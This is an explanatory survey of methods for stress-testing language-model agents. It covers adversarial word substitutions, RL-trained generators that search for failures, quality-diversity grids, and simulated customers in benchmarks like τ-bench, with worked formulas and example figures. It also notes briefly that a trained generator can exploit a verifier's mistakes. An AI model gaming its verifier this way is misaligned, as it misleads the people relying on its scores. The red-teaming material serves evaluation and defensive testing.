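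Jin and colleagues reported that human judges found their altered sentences acceptable in grammar and similar in meaning to the originals. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded nearly the opposite in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They combined people's ratings of individual word swaps with a probability calculation and estimated that 96% to 99% of the altered texts from four such methods did not preserve the meaning. The two results partly reflect different questions. "Nip" is a poor synonym for "pinch", but the sentence is still a refund request. For a test case, it matters more whether the correct answer has changed, although text that nobody would write is weak evidence about customers either way.

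The best-known estimate of how often automatic methods produce invalid adversarial examples comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the AdvGLUE benchmark. The researchers ran a range of these methods, including TextFooler, on five language tasks and then filtered the output. In their summary, they report that around 90% of the examples were invalid because the change altered the meaning or misled people as well as models.

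The details suggest a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. The filters dropped examples that failed to fool two other models or changed too much of the text, and neither fault proves that an example is invalid. Five people then labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues rejected 30% to 40% of these because fewer than four people agreed, and another 20% to 30% because the agreed label differed from the original one. So they rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the examples that people labelled.

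Even that range may not apply to the raw output. People saw only examples that had fooled three models. When an example's correct answer has changed, a model that reads it properly is counted as fooled, so the filter may have raised the share of invalid examples. Some odd examples also passed every check. In one question about which strangers had most influenced your life, "influenced" had become "infected". Examples with typing errors stayed valid most often, probably because readers can tell which word was meant.

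These figures describe methods and small models from around 2020, but they are still a useful warning about any search that changes text until a model's answer changes.

### Training a generator to find failures

A developer can train a language model to write inputs from scratch that the tested model gets wrong. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* for models that answer questions about photographs. The generator takes a photograph and writes questions about it, and the tested model answers them. A third model, the verifier, judges whether each question is clear and answerable from the photograph, and whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning trains only the generator, making its outputs more likely if they earned a higher reward than others.

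In simplified notation, the aim is to find the generator π with the highest expected reward:

max over π of E[R(q)], where q is a question written by π

R(q) = a · (D_meaning + D_opening) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the tested model answers correctly. The constant a sets the size of the reward, and b sets the size of the penalty for invalid questions. The generator is therefore rewarded only for valid questions that the model gets wrong.

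The two D terms reward diversity. D_meaning is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same photograph. D_opening is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words. With a = 1, a failure with a similarity of 0.3 and a new opening scores 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. A near-copy with a similarity of 0.95 and an opening already recorded nine times scores 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

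When Jain and colleagues trained a generator with neither diversity term, the tested model got 66.7% of the valid questions wrong, but the generator kept reusing a few templates, such as questions starting with "How many". With both terms, the failure rate fell to 47.6%, while the number of distinct skills tested rose from 108 to 126. An untrained generator, which only followed instructions, produced a failure rate of 32.2%. The tested model was the same in all three cases, so the failure rate depends on the generator as well as the model.

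About one question in six was still invalid after training. The team sensibly used a separate model for the final scoring, since a generator trained on one verifier's judgments can learn to exploit that verifier's mistakes. Human raters agreed with the scoring model on 80% of its judgments of validity and 75% of its judgments of failure. The wording also became less natural. Late in training, a question might describe an object by its "surface sprinkled with granular elements", where a person would just name it.

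*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a different target for a generator of mathematics and programming tasks. It favours valid tasks that a model solves only some of the time, because those are the most useful for training. This target would also help with testing, because one success shows that a task is solvable, while a task that the model always fails may be broken. But a tester who kept only the tasks with mixed results would discard the most consistent failures, which are often the ones most worth fixing.

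### Keeping the worst failure in each cell

Another way to avoid copies is to divide the possible inputs into a grid and store only one input per cell. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies it to questions for training language models. For the shop, the rows could be topics, such as wrong size, damaged goods and late returns, and the columns could be styles, such as formal, misspelled and AAVE. The search begins with a few existing messages in their cells and repeats these steps:

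1. Pick a stored message and have a language model change it, perhaps by turning a wrong-size request into one about damage.
2. Decide which cell the new message belongs to.
3. Run the agent on the message several times and record the share of failures.
4. Store the message if its cell is empty, or if it causes failures more often than the message already there.

The search produces a map with one cell for each combination of topic and style, and each cell holds the worst failure found so far. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), which tests models that control robots, scores such a map by adding up the highest failure rate in each cell, so fifty copies of one failure count only once.

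Storing the highest observed rate overstates the true rate, though, because an agent's failures are partly due to chance. Suppose every message in a cell makes the agent fail 20% of the time, and the search tries 50 messages, running each one five times. There is a 95% chance that the agent fails three or more times on at least one message, which would make the map show a failure rate of 60% or higher for that cell. The shop can correct this by rerunning the stored messages and using only the new results.

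Grids also become impractical when there are many features. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested in-car assistants, including industrial systems from BMW. A request for a restaurant could vary in cuisine, price, rating, politeness, slang, missing words and more, which gave over 11 million combinations. Their program recombined the features of requests that the assistant had handled badly, as in selective breeding, and GPT-4o-mini turned each combination into a sentence. The diversified versions of the program also rewarded requests that were unlike earlier failures, and regularly substituted new requests for ones that hadn't caused a failure.

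Guided search found many more failures than random testing in nearly all set-ups. The diversified versions found fewer failures than plain search but more types of failure. Sorokin and colleagues compared equally large samples of failures from each method, so the difference in variety isn't due to how many failures each method found. Two experts judged 93.5% of a sample of 50 navigation requests to be valid. However, the definition of failure was strict. A navigation response's score depended partly on how wordy it was and whether it offered a next step, so some responses counted as failures may have found the right restaurant.

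A grid is most useful if the tester reads the results cell by cell. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) had a model write 90 test conversations for an airline agent, covering 30 policy requirements with three kinds of scenario each. Yadav deliberately broke the agent in seven ways. Removing the tool that cancels bookings lowered the pass rate by 67 points on the 12 conversations that involved it, but by only 8 points over all 90, which was below the 10-point threshold Yadav had set in advance for reporting a drop. Each conversation ran only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but averaging over all 90 conversations necessarily shrinks a drop confined to 12 of them.

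The grid did not help with failures it had no cell for. Yadav deleted the rule about cancelling within 24 hours, but none of the 90 conversations covered that rule. Another change made the agent hand every customer over to a human. The affected conversations were spread across the grid because it had no category for handovers.

### People and models writing tests together

A person who writes a test can usually tell whether it makes sense. Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset, relied on this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. As Wang and colleagues describe it, people wrote statements to fool the current model. The developers trained a stronger model on a dataset that included these statements, and people then wrote harder ones for that model. In one example, which word substitution would not have produced,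 the passage describes a Slovakian fashion model who appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the statement is that she lives in Italy. The passage doesn't establish whether she does, but the tested models treated the statement as a contradiction.

*Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) turned the approach into a public website where a writer submits an example and immediately sees the model's response. The platform also has a separate page for validating examples, which *Dynatask* (2022) shows along with the tools for adding new tasks. The platform requires a task, a live model and people's time, and it produces validated examples, collected over several rounds as the models improve.

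People who write adversarial test cases can also repeat themselves. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses of the model they are trying to fool, and that the resulting data may overemphasize rare events. Writers who are paid for fooling a model also have a reason to reuse a trick that works.

In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg published in 2022, a person chooses a topic and gives some examples, a language model suggests many more, and the person judges the tested model's responses. The failures guide the next suggestions. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) shows a session with an extended version, AdaTest++. The user is testing a model that labels sentences as positive or negative, and has narrowed the topic from "Profession" to "Sanitation work". The model has failed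 four of the six tests on that topic because it treats sanitation jobs as negative. The user can mark a result as "Not sure", which keeps ambiguous cases from counting as failures.

According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. But its suggestions resemble the examples they start from, so a session can fill up with versions of one bug until the person changes the topic. Running out of failures also isn't good evidence that none are left. Ribeiro and Lundberg tested until failures became hard to find, but *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports that another tool, CoDev, revealed more bugs on the same data and concepts.

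### Validity checks for current agents

A test for an agent can be invalid in more ways than a sentence can. A test for a shop's agent, for instance, may refer to an order that doesn't exist or require the agent to follow a rule the shop doesn't have. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) presents AgentEval, which talks to an agent, maps the steps in its conversations, and writes tests that disrupt one step. For example, the simulated customer asks for reservation details without having said which reservation. AgentEval's own generator has to guess what the agent should do next.

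Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, tried to reduce the guessing with a program that collects rules the agent states in its replies, such as "unworn goods can come back within 30 days". The program writes tests that either satisfy or break a rule, then varies them using a list of 91 instructions, for example by changing a number or leaving out a required detail. It learns from earlier results which instructions to use and, unusually, prefers those whose tests the agent passes. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent follows its policy most of the time, so a failed test is fairly likely to be defective.

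They generated 1,176 tests for an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in four areas of τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the agent's policy, tools and data, and judged 74% to 88% of the tests valid, depending on the area. The agent failed 15 of the valid tests in a fresh run, and a human expert confirmed a real fault in 12 of those 15 failures, or 80%. In the manual check by Cho and colleagues, about 62% of apparent failures were real. Ten of the 12 confirmed faults came from the varied tests, so the program still found failures despite its preference for passes.

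The same checks found more problems in AgentEval's tests. Between 22% and 36% of the tests were reasonable but required behaviour that the agent's policy and tools didn't define, often a general courtesy such as asking for a missing detail. The expert confirmed only 6 of the 13 faults that the checking model reported from AgentEval's tests, but all 12 from AdaT²'s.

The validity figures depend on which model checks the tests. On a sample of 60 tests, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the expert on 85%, while two models from other companies agreed on only 65% and 67%. The expert was one of the researchers and had seen the models' verdicts before reviewing the failures. If an agent consistently misapplies a rule, it will state the wrong rule in its replies, and AdaT² will write tests that treat that rule as correct, which someone can catch only by comparing the tests with the written policy.

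*ProbeLLM* (2026) grounds its search in verifiable evidence and groups failures into recurring types, but it still recommends human review to confirm that the results are correct. Automated validity checks are now good enough to make the remaining failures worth a person's time, but they don't replace human review.

### Why the search's failure rate isn't the users'

Even if every test is valid, a search deliberately distorts the mixture of messages, because it spends its attempts on the inputs most likely to fail. In principle, the shop can correct for this by reweighting the results. Let p(x) be the probability that a user sends message x, q(x) the probability that the generator produces it, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails on it. Then

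user failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

The last expression is the average, over the generator's messages, of failure times the ratio p(x)/q(x). The ratio gives less weight to messages the generator produces too often and more to those it produces too rarely.

Suppose most customers ask about one order, some ask about two at once, and a few change their mind partway through a message ("refund it, no wait, send me a bigger size"). The search has found that these changes of mind make the agent fail.

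| Kind of message | Users (p) | Generator (q) | Failure rate (f) | Ratio (p/q) | q × f × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 94% | 10% | 2% | 9.4 | 1.88% |
| Two orders | 5% | 30% | 20% | 0.167 | 1.00% |
| Change of mind | 1% | 60% | 50% | 0.0167 | 0.50% |

The agent fails on 36.2% of the generated messages (0.2 + 6 + 30), but only 3.38% of the customers' messages. More than half of the failures customers encounter come from plain requests about one order, which the search rarely generated.

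The correction is also sensitive to chance. If the shop generates 100 messages, only about ten will concern one order. With a 2% failure rate, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten fails, in which case the estimate leaves out the largest source of failures. If one fails, it adds 9.4 points to the estimate.

The identity breaks down if users send messages that the generator never produces, because q(x) is then zero and the ratio is undefined. Suppose 4% of customers mix English and Spanish but the generator writes only English, and the one-order share is therefore 90%. The three kinds in the table now contribute 3.3% to the failure rate. The real rate could be anywhere from 3.3% (if the agent handles every mixed message) to 7.3% (if it handles none), and testing more English messages won't narrow that range.

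The ratio may also be unknown. If 3% of customers change their mind instead of 1%, and one-order messages fall to 92%, the failure rate is 4.34%. The generated data doesn't show which share is right, so the shop has to count real messages. Counting doesn't work for exact wordings, since most messages occur only once. The generator's probabilities are also hard to determine, because they change as the search learns.

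Grouping messages into kinds, as in the table, avoids this problem. But a search also favours the most confusing wordings within each kind, so the failure rates it measures tend to be too high. If real changes of mind cause failures only 10% of the time, they contribute 0.1 points to the users' failure rate instead of 0.5. If the search stores only its failures, f appears to be 100% everywhere, and the shop can't recover the users' rate with any set of ratios. It would need a record of every attempt, including those the agent handled correctly.

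## Simulated users that hold whole conversations

Most of the tests described so far consist of one message that contains everything the agent needs. A customer who opens with "hi, the boots didn't work out" supplies almost none of that information, and the agent can then fail in ways that a single-message test can't reveal. For example, it may guess which order the customer means and keep that guess after the customer mentions a different purchase.

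Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this kind of failure by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the model must work out how long Jay will take to get 60 snowballs ready if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready, then reveals at most one fact per message. Across six kinds of task, 15 models averaged about 90% when given the whole instruction at once and 65% when given it in pieces. The models tended to fill gaps with guesses, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it too heavily.

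The set-up favored the models, because the simulated user would eventually reveal every fact and a conversation counted as a success if any attempt was correct. The models were from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

### The parts of a user simulator

Together with the grader, a user simulator has six parts, shown here for the boots.

| Part | In the boots test |
|---|---|
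| Hidden goal | Get a refund for order 4471 and refuse an exchange |
| Known facts | Name, postcode, order number; the boots are too small and unworn |
| Persona | Friendly, writes short messages in lower case |
| Rule for revealing information | Give the order number only when the agent asks for it |
| Stopping rule | End after the agent confirms the refund, or after 15 messages |
| Grader | The final database shows one refund, for order 4471 |

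The agent sees only the customer's messages, and the simulator sees only the agent's replies, not the tool calls behind them. The simulator's list of facts has to be complete, because if a postcode is missing, for example, the simulator may invent one, and the agent will rightly refuse to go on.

The rule for how a simulated user reveals information can be strict or loose. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose whichever unrevealed fact best fitted the conversation, so the simulated user would usually answer the agent's questions. Other test cases make the user's request depend on what the agent does. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to exchange a water bottle and a lamp, but will exchange only the lamp if the agent asks for confirmation.

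### One task from instruction to database check

The fictional shop in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. GPT-4 played the customer in 115 retail tasks. In one, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from the same order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple's system. If no full-size clicky keyboard has coloured backlighting, he will take one without a backlight. He wants everything done in one go.

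An agent running on GPT-4o handled the conversation as follows:

1. Yusuf gives the order number and asks about "a couple of exchanges". He declines to share his email address, so the agent identifies him by name and postcode.
2. The agent asks which items he wants to exchange. Yusuf starts with the keyboard and doesn't mention the thermostat.
3. The agent looks up the stock and finds two full-size clicky keyboards, neither with coloured lighting. Yusuf picks the one without a backlight, as his instructions require, and confirms.
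4. The agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. The tool changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
5. Yusuf brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one and he confirms, but the tool returns an error because it accepts only delivered orders.
6. The agent passes the case to a human, with a note that wrongly describes the order as still marked delivered.

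The grader then compares the final database with the expected one, in which a single call exchanges both items. They differ, so the agent scores 0. Under the shop's policy, the exchange tool works only once per order, and the agent must collect every item to be exchanged before calling it. Each of the agent's replies looks reasonable on its own, and the agent might well have passed if Yusuf had named both items in one message.

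The simulator arguably contributed to the failure by raising the items separately, although Yusuf wanted everything done in one go. Yao and colleagues still hold the agent responsible, because real customers don't know such rules either. That is fair in this case, since Yusuf had mentioned at the start that he had a couple of exchanges to make.

A task's score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first checks the database, and the second checks whether the agent's messages include required information, such as a refund amount. An agent can pass both and still break the policy, for example by processing a return without asking for confirmation.

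For the database check to be fair, each task must have only one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until no ambiguity remained. As a result, the simulated customers probably have clearer wishes than many real ones.

They also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate for the task is

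pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

GPT-4o's pass^1 on the retail tasks was 61%, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If the agent had had a 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so it must have handled some tasks reliably and failed repeatedly on others. Newer models do much better. The best of eight open models compared on the retail tasks of *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, scored 85%.

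The simulator's mistakes matter more as agents improve. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two annotators checked 194 conversations and found four, or about 2%, in which the simulated user made an error that could have caused the task to fail. Such errors hardly matter for an agent that fails on 40% of tasks, but they could account for about two-fifths of the failures of an agent that fails on only 5%. The annotators also checked only whether the simulator kept the task solvable, not whether it wrote like a customer.

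*τ²-Bench* (2025) extends the method to tasks where the user also has tools, such as when a customer must change a setting on their own phone. It can also run the same problems without a user, giving the agent all the tools. Comparing the two results shows how much of an agent's difficulty comes from communicating with the user.

### Difficult users and faulty tools

The simplest way to add an edge case is to change the simulated user's persona. *ECom-Bench* (2025) varied three traits in the simulator's prompt while an agent running on GPT-4o handled 20 customer-support tasks. The agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, patient and clear customers. Changing one trait at a time lowered this to 55.0% for angry customers, 48.1% for impatient ones and 45.0% for vague ones. Changing all three lowered it to 40.0%.

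It makes sense that vagueness did more damage than anger, since an angry customer can still supply every fact. But the researchers chose tasks where the persona was likely to matter, and 20 tasks are too few to support conclusions about small differences. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 30% to 10%, or from six tasks to two.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) defines four kinds of difficult behaviour, based on marketing research and studies of real conversations. The simulated users ask for services the agent doesn't offer, wander off the subject, lose patience, or send incomplete messages such as "I want to res". Because these describe what the user does, it is easier for a tester to check whether the simulator followed its instructions than if it had been told to be "difficult".

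He and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, set traits inside the simulator's model instead of in its prompt. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A common way to find a direction for impatience is to average the activations over impatient messages and over similar patient ones, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the difference while the simulator writes makes its messages more impatient:

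h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction for the trait, and α sets its strength. Adding a second direction produces a customer who is both impatient and confused. He and colleagues reported that performance on τ-bench tasks with such users fell by an average of 2% to 30%, depending on the agent's model.

This method lets testers adjust how impatient the simulated customer is, whereas the word "impatient" may produce different behavior in different models. It requires access to the model's activations, and the tester still has to choose α. A high enough α will make the simulated customer more impatient than any the shop has had, so a large drop in success is informative only if real customers are that impatient.

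Testers can also make the tools fail while keeping the simulated customer the same. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls at random, and a 10% rejection rate noticeably lowered success at every level of difficulty. At that rate, if handling a return takes eight calls, the chance that at least one is rejected is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸).

Random rejection is a simple fault because the agent can usually try again. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) models its faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. These faults can be permanent or intermittent, and they include error messages, wrong content and late replies. In the shop, a refund might go through without its confirmation arriving, and an agent that simply retried would refund the customer twice.

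*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added user noise and tool noise to existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench. Every model did worse with either kind of noise, and tool noise did more harm. The researchers suggest that user noise may have done less harm partly because a simulated user is harder to control than a tool, so the intended noise doesn't always reach the agent.

The persona can also specify a dialect. The drift back to standard grammar that Oh and colleagues observed is a particular risk in long conversations, so testers should count dialect features in both the first and last messages. Studies with people, such as *Lost in Simulation* (2026), are needed to test whether the agent succeeds as often with these simulated users as with real speakers of the dialect.

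### Prompting a general model or training a new one

Most simulators are general models given a prompt, an approach that is cheap and makes the simulator easy to change. But developers have trained these models to be helpful assistants, and real users behave differently. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained UserLM-8b to write the user's side of a conversation.

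The model was trained on about 344,000 English conversations, drawn from an initial set of about 384,000 in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised each user's overall goal without the details. A conversation with three user messages yields four training examples. In the first, the model is given only the goal and learns to predict the opening message. In the next two, it is also given the conversation so far and learns to predict the user's next message. In the last, it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

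Without a goal, testers can't direct the simulator to a task, but if the goal is complete, the simulator mostly repeats its wording. Naous and colleagues also got better results by starting from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, than from one already trained as an assistant.

They measured the fit to real users with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. On conversations from a separate collection, UserLM-8b's perplexity was 7.4, while that of the assistant version of Llama 3 8B was 36.3. They also compared the simulators' behaviour:

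| Measure | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeps to the original goal | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |
| Ends conversations when real users did (0–100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |

In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually answered its own question. In the shop example, a simulator that does this might start explaining the returns policy to the agent.

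Trained simulators make different mistakes from prompted ones. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat conversations averaged 4.3 turns. Conversations averaged 7.9 turns with a simulator prompted with a persona and goal, and 3.6 with one trained on users' messages without further guidance.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks in conversation with each simulator. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of itself played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks for comparison.

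Some of the drop may also come from faulty test cases. UserLM-8b conveyed only about three-quarters of the information in the tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't solve a problem if the user leaves out a necessary number. UserLM-8b was also much more likely to add its own demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also omit details and add demands, but a test is fair only if the grader accounts for these changes. The trained simulator's language is more natural, but testers have less control over the task. For training assistants, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also found an advantage for simulators trained on human data.

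### Profiles from real conversations

A third method keeps the general model but gives it a real person's writing habits. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to extract 7,275 profiles from WildChat. A profile contains up to 15 commands, each describing a habit, and most include examples from the user's own messages to show how far to take it. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food". The simulator also receives a task and instructions to change only how it writes.

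To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 real conversations with and without profiles. GPT-4o judged whether each simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions. Without a profile, the match on writing style was only 6.2%, because the simulator wrote polite, well-punctuated prose whoever it was imitating. It turned a student's "can u list three things" into a greeting followed by a formal request for help. With a profile, the match on style rose to 26.2%.

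The overall match rose from 24.2% to 45.3%, but this average includes technical knowledge, on which the simulator matched about 93% of the time either way. On the other four dimensions, the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, so about two-thirds of the judgments were still mismatches. Even 33.3% may overstate the match, because Zhu and colleagues removed examples that came from the conversation being simulated but kept the commands. Only 70 of the 600 profiles came entirely from other conversations.

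They also studied how simulators respond to the emotional instructions in τ-bench's original tasks. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. The agent can therefore face a very different customer in the same test case, depending on which model simulates the customer.

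Removing the emotional instructions raised the agent's success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, averaged over six simulator models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the instructions had made the tasks artificially difficult by adding to the complexity of multi-step retail requests. Exaggerated acting by the simulators can't fully explain the improvement, since the largest gain, 16.7 points, came with GPT-4o, which had hardly exaggerated.

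Adding real profiles to the simplified tasks lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail. These drops are too small to be convincing, because results from three runs with different profiles typically spanned 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail. The effect also varied with the simulator and the type of task, from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3.

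The transcripts are more informative. In one, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. This is a realistic misunderstanding that a shop would want to find. In another, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times but accepted a cancellation at once. The simulator did not follow its instructions, so the failure is weak evidence about the agent.

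*Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) trained a user simulator on profiles extracted from conversations. It predates the system that Zhu and colleagues describe as the first to base simulated users on real behaviour. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) goes further by learning a numerical representation of users, from which it can generate new users instead of reusing those in the logs.

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups on 2,460 tasks and found that you can't tell from a model's conversation whether it will act in line with its persona. A simulated impatient customer in the shop's tests should sometimes give up and leave, as well as complain about the wait.

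### Testing before release

Much of this work comes from companies that have their own agents to test. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, published τ-bench, and Salesforce published RealUserSim. Other companies sell simulated testing as a service. Together AI, a cloud provider, advertises an integration of its evaluation service with Collinear AI's TraitMix, which controls traits through a model's activations. A development team picks traits such as impatience or confusion, chooses the kinds of conversation to simulate, and has another model judge the results. Together AI promises realistic data that shows how agents truly perform, but evidence of realism has to come from comparing simulated users with people, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does.

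To decide whether to release a new version of its agent, the shop could run the old and new versions against a simulator, using the same goals and personas for both. It would then read the transcripts of any test case that only the new version fails, since the simulator may have caused the failure, as it did when the airline customer gave in too early.

Detecting a small change in the overall success rate takes many conversations. Suppose the old version succeeds 85% of the time, and the shop wants to detect a drop of 3 points. For the drop to exceed two standard errors, each version needs about 1,100 independent conversations. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents per conversation for the agent and simulator together. At that rate, the comparison would cost roughly $1,300. Repeating 100 tasks eleven times would cost the same but reveal less about requests outside those tasks.

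The shop also has to use the same simulator, with the same instructions, for both versions. According to Zhu and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation* found that switching only the simulator's model can change an agent's success rate by up to 9 points, three times the drop the shop is trying to detect.

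## How simulated users differ from real ones

When two simulators give different success rates for the same agent, testers need results from real people to tell which rate is more accurate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University, collected such results for τ-bench. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups each worked through the full set, producing 495 conversations in total. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every conversation, so differences in the results come from the customers or from chance.

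After each conversation, the participants answered a survey about whether the agent completed the task and how the conversation went. Language models answered the same questions about the conversations.

### The fidelity index and the calibration error

The researchers summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores:

- **Communication style** covers message length, politeness and similar habits.
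- **Information** covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- **Clarification** covers expressions of doubt, questions and challenges such as "are you sure?"
- **Reaction to errors** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- **Ratings** measures how close the model's survey answers are to people's.
- **Success** is 100 × (1 − calibration error).

Each of the four behavioural scores averages several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

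100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48.

The calibration error measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers adapted it from *Lost in Simulation*, which compared simulated customers with people in four countries. They sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, judged by the agent's average success rate on each task across all the simulators. Then

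calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |s_b − h_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates in that group with the simulator and with people. Suppose the shop has 100 tasks in three groups.

| Tasks | Number | Success with simulator | Success with people | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 50% | 30% | 0.2 × 20 = 4 points |
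| Medium | 30 | 70% | 60% | 0.3 × 10 = 3 points |
| Easy | 50 | 90% | 92% | 0.5 × 2 = 1 point |

The calibration error is 8 points. The overall success rates, 76% and 70%, differ by only 6 points because the simulator's rate is too low on easy tasks and too high on the others, so the errors partly cancel.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. Comparing the groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, which is the realistic ceiling because no two groups of people behave identically.

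| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

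Most simulators are weakest on style. The median simulator's calibration error against people was 0.123, but groups of people also differed from one another by 0.081, so much of a typical simulator's error may be ordinary variation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as people matched one another's, although it behaved very differently from them. A single index hides this difference, and the researchers recommend reporting behaviour, success and ratings separately.

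Newer models were not reliably better at playing customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7.

### Why the agent has an easier time

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%.

The transcripts suggest a reason. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account and asked again. When it asked which order he meant, he answered, "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, then confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message. The agent never had to interpret a fragment or ask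 twice for a missing fact, and the conversation took three turns.

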